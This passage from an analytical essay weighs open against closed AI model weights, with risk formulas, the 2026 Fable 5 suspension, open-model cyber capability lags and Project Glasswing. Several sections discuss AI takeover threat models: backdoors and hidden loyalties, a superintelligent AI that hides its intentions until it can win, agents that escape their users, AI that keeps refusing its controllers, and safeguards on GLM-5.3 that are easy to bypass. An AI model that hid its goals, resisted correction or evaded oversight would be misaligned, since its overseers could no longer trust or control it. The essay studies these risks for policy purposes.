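| h = 0.5, but defences stop all of them or none | 97.5% | 87.8% | 50% | about 49% |
| h = 0.5 for a tenth of them, 0.001 for the rest | 99.7% | 89.8% | 60% | about 40% |
| h = 0.001 | 99.995% | 90.0% | 99.0% | about 1% |

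With *h* at 0.5, the closed world is safer until *m* reaches about 99%. Even people who saw a 95% chance of their rulers becoming tyrants should prefer those rulers to a thousand capable actors. With *h* at 0.001, the closed world is safer only until *m* reaches about 1%, so even fairly trustworthy controllers might be more dangerous than the thousand actors.

The 99% figure depends heavily on treating breakthroughs as independent and equally likely. The break-even falls to between 40% and 50% in the two middle rows, which use the more forgiving assumptions from the end of the last section. That is still a lot of misuse, but someone pessimistic about governments could believe it.

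Suppose instead that publishing the weights only halves controller misuse. With *h* at 0.001, the break-even rises from about 1% to about 2%. If publishing them doesn't reduce controller misuse at all, the closed world is safer at every value of *m*, because the same factor multiplies both sides. The argument that open weights protect against tyranny therefore holds only if publishing them makes a seizure of power less likely.

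Misuse also changes how much protection alignment adds. If alignment fails, the controllers have no reliable system to misuse, so *m* no longer applies. With *h* at 0.001, alignment adds at most half a percentage point to the closed world's safety, so once *m* passes about 0.5%, that world is more dangerous than if alignment had failed. With *h* at 0.5, *m* has to pass about 97% before alignment makes the closed world more dangerous.

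The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much misuse risk would cancel the safety benefit of merging five projects into one. With *h* at 0.5 and 99% adoption, a single project has a 99.5% chance of avoiding catastrophe, about two points higher than five projects. If none of the five would misuse its system, merging is worthwhile only if it adds less than about a 2% risk of misuse by the controller. But if racing cut adoption among the five to 80%, their chance of avoiding catastrophe would fall to 59%, and the merged project would be as safe even with a misuse risk of about 40%. Much of the disagreement about a single project is about how badly companies behave when they race.

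Nobody has measured *m*, and there is little reason to treat it as a constant. If each of five companies had an independent 1% chance of misusing its systems, *m* would be about 5%. But rivals can restrain one another, so five companies might still be safer than one.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the American government showed how quickly a few people can withdraw a closed model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later the Commerce Department sent the company a private letter. The letter required American permission before any foreign national, anywhere, could use Fable 5 or the less restricted Mythos 5, according to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*.

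The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Americans therefore lost access too, although the order did not target them. Anthropic's other models kept working.

The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Business Today's *US tells Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, Mythos 5 access* reports that the company replied that the demonstration found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic added that applying this standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases by frontier developers.

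On 26 June the government let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5. It lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, after the public had gone nearly three weeks without Fable 5. In another letter seen by Bloomberg, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. Neither side described the technical changes behind the reversal, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

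A supporter of concentration can point out that the recall worked. If the flaw had been as serious as the government feared, one letter would have cut off every user's access to it the same evening. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on 9 June, the letter could not have recalled the copies people had already downloaded.

The episode also gives critics of concentration an example. A few officials withdrew a product that, by Anthropic's account, had reached hundreds of millions of people, without giving the company detailed reasons. Private talks ended the suspension, although Ghaffary and Eastland report doubts that export controls can lawfully regulate access to a model at all. Foreign customers had even less say. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, responded by raising technological sovereignty, according to Arvutimaailm's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI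 mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), an Estonian trade report.

The government restricted a model but did not turn it against anyone, and it reversed the decision within weeks, so this was not a seizure of power. The suspension is better evidence about who controls closed models than about how likely those in control are to abuse their power. It also suggests that several companies can amount to fewer independent centres of power than their number implies, and five developers that answer to one government may not offer much protection against it. During the same weeks, OpenAI limited the release of its own new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request, while warning that such oversight should not become the long-term default.

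### Checks on the controllers

People who favour concentration can reply that societies already know how to restrain the powerful. *AI-Enabled Coups* itself recommends ways to lower *m* without publishing any weights. Developers would add rules against helping with coups to their government contracts and to the documents that specify how their models should behave. Legislatures would set principles for how officials may use advanced AI.

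Laws like these have to take effect early. They restrain a company or a president who still depends on courts, employees and police, but do much less once aligned systems have replaced the people who would enforce them. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would concretely stop a single project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had enormous power, and they have not seen a convincing answer. They think rivals are a more robust check, because a company that needs to compete cannot just decide to stop competing.

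Independent experts could audit a model and its training for hidden loyalties before an army or a ministry relied on it. They might still miss a well-made backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the system's behaviour. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that someone might even insert one without the AGI being aware of it. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that governments limit the damage by buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one disloyal model does not compromise them all.

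Control can also be divided when few projects develop advanced AI. Forethought suggests that a central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, while private companies adapted its models and competed to sell them. If several projects remained, the leader might have to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best model. Several governments could also develop AGI together. Forethought explores this idea in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which it describes as unfinished.

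The most direct reply is to train AI systems to refuse to help anyone seize power. Machines that replaced soldiers could then refuse, as the soldiers could have. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect that an AGI that really had the goal of resisting misuse would usually succeed, because it would be more capable than the people trying to misuse it.

Such a system still counts as aligned if its developer intended the refusal, but the developer might later change its mind. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish static alignment, in which a system's goals match its controllers' present goals, from dynamic alignment, in which they keep matching as the controllers' goals change. A dynamically aligned system would stop refusing to help with a coup once its controllers wanted one. A system that kept refusing would protect better against a corrupted developer, but it would be harder to correct if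 its training had gone wrong. Many safety researchers want AI to be correctable because training can go wrong.

A narrow refusal might avoid most of this conflict. A system could accept shutdown and correction in general, yet refuse to plan a coup or train a successor with hidden loyalties. The developer could still retrain it to remove the refusal unless other people controlled the training process, so the refusal would be only as reliable as the audits and divided control around it.

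### Would open weights stop a power grab?

Publishing the weights would be the most direct way to break up exclusive access. If journalists, opposition parties and foreign governments had the same model as the plotters, the plotters would no longer be the only ones with superhuman help. But running a model takes processors. Each compressed copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro needs eighteen, so an organisation with a million processors could run about 55,000 copies at once, while a newspaper with eighteen could run one.

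One copy of an AI model may be enough to spot a forged document or find a flaw in a new law, but it would not match tens of thousands of copies hacking networks, designing weapons and writing to every voter individually. People who rent their processors would also depend on the companies that own the data centres, and those companies might belong to the plotters or obey a government the plotters controlled.

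Open weights would give only limited protection against hidden loyalties. Outsiders could inspect the published model, but they would need to know that the army was running the same one, and most releases come without the training data that would help them find a backdoor. A hidden loyalty in the published model could also spread to everything people built from that model. Published weights would do almost nothing against an openly loyal AI workforce, because citizens who had the software that flies the army's drones would still lack the drones themselves.

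Openness would do more to reduce misuse by whoever controls the AI if computing power were also widely spread. Forethought proposes selling weights to several large rivals, which would have the processors to run them. This would avoid creating thousands of capable actors. The public would still depend on those rivals to act on its behalf, and the rivals would have to be independent of any government that might attempt a coup.

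## The case that wide availability protects people

Defenders of open weights mostly argue that everyday safety work, such as finding a model's flaws or protecting a hospital's network, goes better when many people have the model, and few base their case on the risk of coups. If they are right about safety work, openness lowers the breakthrough chance, *h*, and may also make it more likely that somebody solves alignment.

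### The July 2026 letter

In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering action against open models. Kimi K3 had just come close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Twenty-five companies and groups responded on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

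Most of the letter is about the economy. The signatories argue that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and keep customers from depending on one supplier. Two paragraphs cover safety. In them, the signatories concede that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they say that defenders need models comparable to the attackers', that outsiders can find and fix flaws in an open model, and that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure".

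Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face were among the first to sign the letter. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed, and that these leaders in closed models would gain most from a crackdown on open models. Google and OpenAI had signed by 27 July. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August, but Anthropic was still not among them.

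Many signatories earn more when more people run their own models. Nvidia sells the processors, and others rent out servers or host open models for a fee. Closed developers have the opposite interest. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, fear that rules written in the name of safety could protect the largest companies from competitors. OpenAI signed the letter and has an open model of its own, but The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* mentions claims that it still lobbies against open weights.

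Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, replied to the letter on 27 July. He opposed a ban on open models. He admitted that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but said that had never been his goal. He agreed with much of the letter's economic case but disputed two of its safety claims: that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

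### Studying alignment from outside

The AI researcher Beren Millidge expects alignment to come more from practical trial and error than from a theoretical breakthrough. If he is right, researchers need to study what happens inside models (interpretability) and change how models behave. Interpretability requires access to a model's internal activity, and most methods of changing its behaviour require its weights. People who can only send requests to a closed model can do very little of this work.

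In 2023, about eight months after Meta released its first Llama model, Millidge guessed that even the largest laboratories had no more than about 50 people each working on interpretability and alignment, or a few hundred in total. Universities and hobbyists could supply many times that number. He also expected them to try a wider range of ideas, since researchers at the laboratories work in large teams and follow one another's results closely. He imagined a decree in 2019 that barred anyone from releasing another large model, including GPT-2. The last large open language model would then have been BERT, an early Google system, and the field would have lost almost all its recent interpretability work on language models, most of which used GPT-2 and Llama.

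Open models also help people make AI more capable. But Millidge thinks closing the weights would slow capabilities work less than alignment work, because companies have strong commercial reasons to improve capabilities anyway and can build most products without seeing a model's internals.

Researchers often use open models. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, identified about 157,000 scientific papers that used language models between January 2023 and June 2026. Of the 2026 papers that relied on a single model family, 44% used an open-weight one. Of those that used several families, 87% included at least one open-weight family. The figures cover all research, not only alignment, and some of the papers could have used a closed model instead. Alibaba's Qwen accounted for half of the open-weight use in the single-family papers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser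 to the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

Protective value does not include this benefit, because it compares a world where alignment has succeeded with one where it has failed, regardless of how likely success is. In world A from the first section, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 90% if alignment succeeds and 40% if it fails. If success and failure are equally likely, the overall chance is 65%. If open weights raised the chance of success to 70% but lowered the chance of avoiding catastrophe after success to 80%, and the chance after failure stayed at 40%, the overall chance would be 68%. Openness would then make the world slightly safer, even though successful alignment would protect people less. Better research could not make world C safe, because even if alignment were certain to succeed there, the chance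 of avoiding catastrophe would be only 45%.

Millidge made his conclusion conditional on open models trailing the leading laboratories by a significant margin. He would change his mind if open models began to advance the frontier, or if someone released code for capable agents that could escape their users and survive on the internet. Open models had not overtaken closed ones by late 2026, but on some tasks the gap was much smaller than he had assumed.

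### Defence and resilience

Defenders sometimes need a model that will do what an attacker's model does, as Hugging Face found when commercial models refused to analyse the code used against it. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) predicts that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and argues that policy should concentrate on resilience, meaning society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. A request for a persuasive email usually doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or fraud. Mail filters and banks have more context, so they are better placed to stop the fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor think limits on who may have AI would be hard to enforce and would make society more fragile by concentrating AI in a few providers.

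Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a related programme in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He wants people to speed up technologies that protect without making attack easier, such as secure software and air filtering against pandemics, and he distrusts concentrated control of AI. But downloading a model does not build or install air filters. Buterin also does not rely on wide access alone. In a 2025 follow-up, he suggested preparing a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two in an emergency.

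The earlier formula shows how much defences would have to improve for an open world to be as safe as a closed one. With *h* at 0.5 and 99% adoption, a closed world of five actors has a 97.5% chance of avoiding catastrophe. For an open world of a thousand actors to match it, *h* would have to fall to 0.0025, a two-hundredfold improvement, because there are two hundred times as many actors. If the closed world also has a 10% chance of controller misuse, the open world needs only about a fortyfold improvement. If there is no such misuse but defences stop either every unaligned system or none, it needs about a twentyfold improvement.

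People who share Narayanan and Kapoor's outlook would probably reject the starting figure for *h*. If *h* is already tiny, a world with open weights does not need such a large improvement.

Whether wide availability protects people may also depend on the kind of attack. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days. Amodei worries that in biology, a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. Giving both sides the same model would not help the defenders much if they also needed factories, clinical trials and millions of vaccinations.

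### Marginal risk

Releasing a model adds less danger than its abilities suggest if people could already do the same dangerous things without it. The added danger is called the model's marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out six steps for assessing marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They concluded that existing research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models for many feared threats.

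Here is how the steps might apply to a new open model that writes convincing fraudulent emails. The numbers are invented.

1. **Identify the threat.** Criminals use the model to write a personal email to each bank customer, and some customers send them money.
2. **Estimate the existing risk.** Criminals already write such emails by hand or with older models.
3. **Account for existing defences.** Mail filters and bank checks stop most attempts, but 1,000 people a month still lose money.
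4. **Estimate what the release adds.** The new model writes slightly better emails, and the number of victims rises to 1,100. The marginal risk is 100 victims a month.
5. **Ask how easily people can defend against the addition.** If banks delay first payments to new recipients by a day and this stops a third of the frauds, the number of victims falls to about 730, fewer than before the release.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The estimate assumes that older models are nearly as good and that criminals cannot send many more emails than before. If either assumption is wrong, the release could add far more than 100 victims.

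Anthropic reasoned in a similar way during the Fable 5 suspension, when it argued that other public models could find the same software flaws.

Releasing a model openly can add more harm when the model is at the frontier. Suppose it can find unknown flaws in the banks' own software, which no widely available model could do before. Very few criminals could previously carry out such an attack, so the release would account for nearly all the resulting harm. The banks built their defences against weaker attackers, and earlier releases don't give a good estimate of what would happen.

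Releasing a model's weights can do harm even when a closed model has the same ability. The release should be compared with what criminals could do with the closed model despite its developer's controls. Releasing a model well behind the frontier barely changes *n*, because it mostly gives people another version of something they already have, but a release at the frontier can raise *n* from five to thousands.

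Small marginal risks can add up. If ten successive releases each increase the harm by 10% over the one before, the total rises to about 2.6 times its original level, even though each developer can truthfully say its own release added little. An assessment therefore also needs a fixed starting point, such as what people could do before the first of these releases.

### Independence from companies and states

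Scott Alexander argues in an Astral Codex Ten essay that an AI can belong to its user only if its weights are open. With a closed model, a company lets people use its property as long as they follow its rules. He thinks that if AI becomes central to people's lives, open weights could determine whether they are "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs".

During the Fable 5 suspension, a business with its own copy of a comparable model could have kept working while Anthropic's customers waited for the American government to reverse its decision. The business would still have needed processors, though, and would eventually have wanted a newer model. Companies can stop releasing the weights of their best models at any time, as Alibaba did when it kept Qwen4-Max closed.

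This is mainly an argument about freedom. A company that raises its prices or refuses reasonable requests can harm people without bringing anyone close to catastrophe. Independence can therefore be a good reason to publish weights even if it hardly changes the probabilities in the formula. Alexander is neutral on open weights overall. He doubts they will be sustainable and thinks people could preserve their independence without them, but in fewer and harder ways.

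### Do varied systems fail separately?

The letter's warning about single points of failure assumes that a wider range of models would not all fail together. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how often existing models make the same mistakes. When two models on a 71-model leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

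Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found a similar pattern among closed models. He gave 568 forecasting questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 he cites as typical for human forecasters. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running the same model were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. By the same calculation, Spiro's three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Buying from three companies may therefore provide much less variety than it seems to.

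But some of this agreement may only mean that certain questions are hard. Two students who both miss the hardest questions in an exam have not necessarily copied from each other. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed data that Kim and colleagues had used and allowed for the difficulty of each question. The unexplained agreement shrank substantially, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. This does not prove that the models are independent, because the method can mistake a weakness shared by all the models in a sample for a hard question.

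Openness does not guarantee variety. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that Qwen's share of new models adapted from existing open ones rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. (Lambert and Brand's firm, Interconnects AI, signed the July letter.) A flaw in Qwen could pass to thousands of models adapted from it. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, might also carry a closed model's errors into open ones. Several developers who each train a model from scratch may provide more variety than thousands of adaptations of one model, whether or not the developers publish their weights.

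All these studies measure wrong answers, and nobody knows whether models that miss the same questions would also fail at alignment together. Even if varied models failed separately, that would not always make people safer. If each of five models has a 10% chance of a serious flaw and the flaws are independent, all five fail together once in 100,000 cases, but there is a 41% chance that at least one fails. If the models are effectively identical, both chances are 10%. Variety therefore helps a hospital that needs one working model as a backup, but it makes a catastrophe about four times as likely when a single failure is enough to cause one.

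### How far the software analogy goes

Open-source software is the letter's main precedent. It supports most of the internet, and the signatories say it showed that transparency can be more secure than obscurity. Anyone can read the code, find a flaw and propose a repair, so users do not have to trust one company to look for problems.

A model's weights are much harder to read than source code, which a programmer can often follow line by line to see what it will do. The weights are billions or trillions of numbers, and researchers have only partial methods for working out what they do together. Outsiders with the weights can still run experiments that the developer of a closed model would not allow, but they cannot find a hidden loyalty just by reading the weights.

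The other difficulty is that software users don't always install published patches. Attackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017 through a flaw in Apache Struts, an open-source program, about two months after its maintainers had released a fix. Equifax had a strong reason to install the fix, because the flaw exposed its own systems.

The user of an open model may have no reason to install a fix. If the flaw is that the model helps people break into banks, it mostly hurts the banks, and a thief who downloaded the model for that purpose will keep the old version. The developer of a closed model can change the model on its servers for every customer at once, including those who don't want the change. Some safeguards might be hard to remove from downloaded weights, but a safeguard that a developer invents after release protects only against people who choose to install it.

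## The case for delaying access, and how long a delay lasts

An intermediate position is that every capability will eventually spread, but access control can still be worth having because it delays the spread.

While only closed models have a dangerous capability, the number of capable actors, *n*, stays near five, but it jumps to thousands once an open-weight model catches up. A delay postpones that jump and gives defenders time to lower the breakthrough chance, *h*. Suppose that the open world has a thousand actors, 99% of whom adopt alignment, that *h* is 0.1 when the capability first appears, and that preparation halves it every two months. If someone publishes the weights immediately, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 37%. After a four-month delay it is 78%, and after eight months it is 94%. If nobody prepares, the chance stays at 37% however long the delay lasts.

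On this view, at any given time a few developers control the newest capabilities, while older ones are openly available. Successful alignment can provide most of the protection while only five developers have a capability, but once others have it, people also depend on the defences they built before then.

### Why capabilities spread while the leaders stay ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how falling training costs can help both leaders and followers. As processors get cheaper and algorithms use them more efficiently, it costs less to train a model to a given level of performance. More actors can then afford that level (the "access effect"), but each actor can also get a better model for the same money (the "performance effect"). The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach new capabilities first, even while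 older ones spread.

Suppose that a capability costs $1 billion to train today and that the cost halves every nine months. A developer with $100 million can afford it after about two and a half years, and one with $10 million after about five. By the time the $100 million developer gets there, the $1 billion developer can afford ten times as much training as it could at the start. If the leader spends *R* times as much as the follower, and costs halve every *T* months, the lag is

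L = T × log₂(R)

This lag stays the same as long as costs fall at a steady rate and the ratio between the two budgets doesn't change.

Evaluators have measured lags much shorter than two and a half years. If a leader outspent a follower ten to one, a five-month lag would require costs to halve every six or seven weeks. That seems too fast, so either the budgets are closer than ten to one or followers benefit from the leaders' work in some way the formula leaves out, such as by copying their models' answers or learning which methods succeed.

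Pilz and his co-authors conclude that the largest spenders have a particular duty to test for dangerous capabilities and tell others what they find, because they will usually discover such capabilities first. Pilz and his co-authors also think governments should prepare for these capabilities to become widely available.

### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, named this preparation time the "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025). It runs from a capability's first appearance at the frontier to its wide availability. Toner doubts that governments can keep a capability scarce for long, since they would have to control more and more people as it became cheaper. She would rather governments treat its first appearance as advance notice and use the buffer to make society more resilient.

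A delay in access is only useful if somebody notices the new capability and tells the people who have to respond. If a company builds a model that can hack into banks and keeps quiet about it, the banks won't use the delay to prepare. The delay also has to be long enough for the defence needed. Five months could be valuable for repairing software but nearly useless for building vaccine factories.

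A Lawfare column is more pessimistic about control, calling the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle." It urges governments to put less effort into guardrails and export bans, and more into cybersecurity. But it also says that the cybersecurity work will take a lot of effort. If so, a few extra months to do it would help, even in the view of someone who expects access control to fail.

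### Waiting for a warning

In his Astral Codex Ten essay, Scott Alexander uses the lag to argue against seeking a ban on open weights now. He writes that if closed systems turned out aligned and open ones dangerous, the aligned systems would have about six months to warn people and plan before the open ones caught up.

Alexander would save political effort for dangers where waiting for the first disaster would be too late, because politicians and voters dislike paying for preparation but react strongly to disasters. He includes a takeover by superintelligent AI, since the AI would hide its intentions until it expected to win. He excludes hacking with open models because, although criminals might do billions of dollars of damage, he thinks governments would ban open weights long before the internet collapsed. He also expects a warning before catastrophic bioterrorism. Most past attempts killed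 nobody, and he argues that AI would make them twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective. He expects that a single anthrax mailing that killed two people with AI's help would lead to a ban.

Alexander concedes that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so quickly, that nobody may attempt an attack in the interval when attacks are only slightly worse than before. If someone attempts one every five years on average, and AI takes two years to get from the doubling to the thousandfold increase, there is a 67% chance that the interval passes without an attempt, and so without a warning. But Alexander expects AI to make attempts more frequent too, and with one a year the chance would fall to 14%. He also thinks the hacking alone would get people's attention.

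A late ban would also leave attackers with every model published before it. Alexander's plan therefore works only if the last model released before the ban is still far from being able to cause a catastrophe, which is more likely if open models improve in small steps.

### How far open models trail

Evaluators measure the capability lag by giving open and closed models the same tests and finding how long ago a closed model first matched the best open model's current score. Three organisations have published most of the figures. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and collects its findings on the lag on its web page *Open-weight models*. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. The American government's Center for AI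 Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* the same month and has since tested GLM-5.3, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

| Evaluator | Open model | What the tests measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier analysis | Best available | General capability | 3 months on average |
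| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available since January 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General capability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber, several benchmarks | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber, short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber, attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
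| CAISI, via The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

Alexander's six months is within this range. The evidence on whether the lag is shrinking is mixed. AISI found that open models released from January to September 2025 trailed by 6 to 10 months in cyber capability, while more recent ones trailed by 4 to 7. Epoch's average lag for general capability rose from three months to four. The organisations use different tests and averaging rules, so a difference of a month or two between their estimates means little.

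A lag in months can also be misleading about how far behind open models still are. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculated that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. Both scored around 51 on an index of general ability, but Claude Fable 5, the best closed model at the time, scored 60. The 3.4-month lag shows how recently closed models had been at the level GLM-5.2 was at in June. It doesn't predict when an open model will reach Fable 5, which could take much longer after a large jump at the frontier.

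Open models tend to look better on public tests, whose questions can end up in training data, than on private ones. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. On a private CAISI test that involved rewriting programs in other languages, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. It trailed Opus 4.8 by 19 points on that test and by 12 on a well-known public one.

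The lag also seems to grow with the length of the task. AISI's short tasks each test a particular skill, such as working out what a program does without its source code, while its simulated networks require a model to plan and carry out a whole attack. One of these networks, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take an expert roughly 20 hours. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on this network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been at the frontier. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. But they fit Amazon's finding of a very large gap on long tasks, and a catastrophic attack would probably be long. However, the simulated networks had no staff trying to stop the intruder, so even the closed models' results may overstate what they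 could do to a well-defended company.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) does not estimate in months how far Kimi K3 trails the frontier. On "The Last Ones", a multi-step attack test, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. ExploitBench asks models to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In late July, open models therefore looked far behind the frontier at turning known flaws into working attacks.

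### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic had announced a model with that skill, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws in that software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic added about 150 more organisations on 2 June (Anthropic, 2026, *Expanding Project Glasswing*).

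The partners found flaws faster than anyone could fix them. By 22 May they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla alone found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Mythos Preview reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. People had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated. By Anthropic's count, it had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75, or 14%. The Cloud Security Alliance, counting flaws of every severity, reports that maintainers had been told about 1,596 and had confirmed patches for 97, about 6%.

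These counts come from the first six weeks, and Anthropic expected many more patches. Software companies conventionally get 90 days to fix a flaw before its discoverer publishes it, and most of that time remained. But Anthropic also admitted that patching was a bottleneck. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked the company to send reports more slowly. Businesses fixing their own code moved faster, using Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Opus 4.7 was generally available, so at least some of the defensive work did not depend on a restricted model.

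In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic withheld the details outsiders would need to check its claims. He also rejected the common view that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Government tests partly support Anthropic on a related skill. On ExploitBench, which measures how well models exploit flaws they already know about, CAISI gave Mythos Preview 57 points, GPT-5.5 41 and Opus 4.8 38. On a set of hacking puzzles, however, GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview by 70 to 66, so Anthropic was not the only company at the frontier.

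On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Selected security partners got access in the meantime. This resembled Anthropic's approach on a smaller scale, but Z.ai had already decided to publish the weights and acknowledged that it would then lose control over how people used the model.

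The two-week hold was about as long as maintainers had needed to patch a single serious flaw. Z.ai claimed that its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, including some in the Linux kernel. Four days into the hold, the software company noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) counted 2,436 findings in Z.ai's public register. Z.ai had disclosed 53 of them and kept the other 2,383 under embargo. The hold can't have given most of the affected projects enough time to protect their users.

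If Z.ai kept to its schedule, it released the weights around 28 August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. By then, the 90-day period had ended for every flaw Anthropic reported by 22 May, but the published patch counts date from 22 May, so they don't show how many maintainers used the period to release a patch. People also have to install a patch before it protects them, and Equifax had not installed its patch two months after it became available.

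Anthropic's researchers tested GLM-5.3 in September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) says that models with abilities similar to those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). The difference between these rates, 12% and 14%, is small enough to be chance. On a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4% of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also scored zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*.

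Attacks had also become cheap. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known flaws into a working exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention, for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Anthropic found the safeguards on GLM-5.3 easy to get around, so they would not have stopped many criminals from doing the same.

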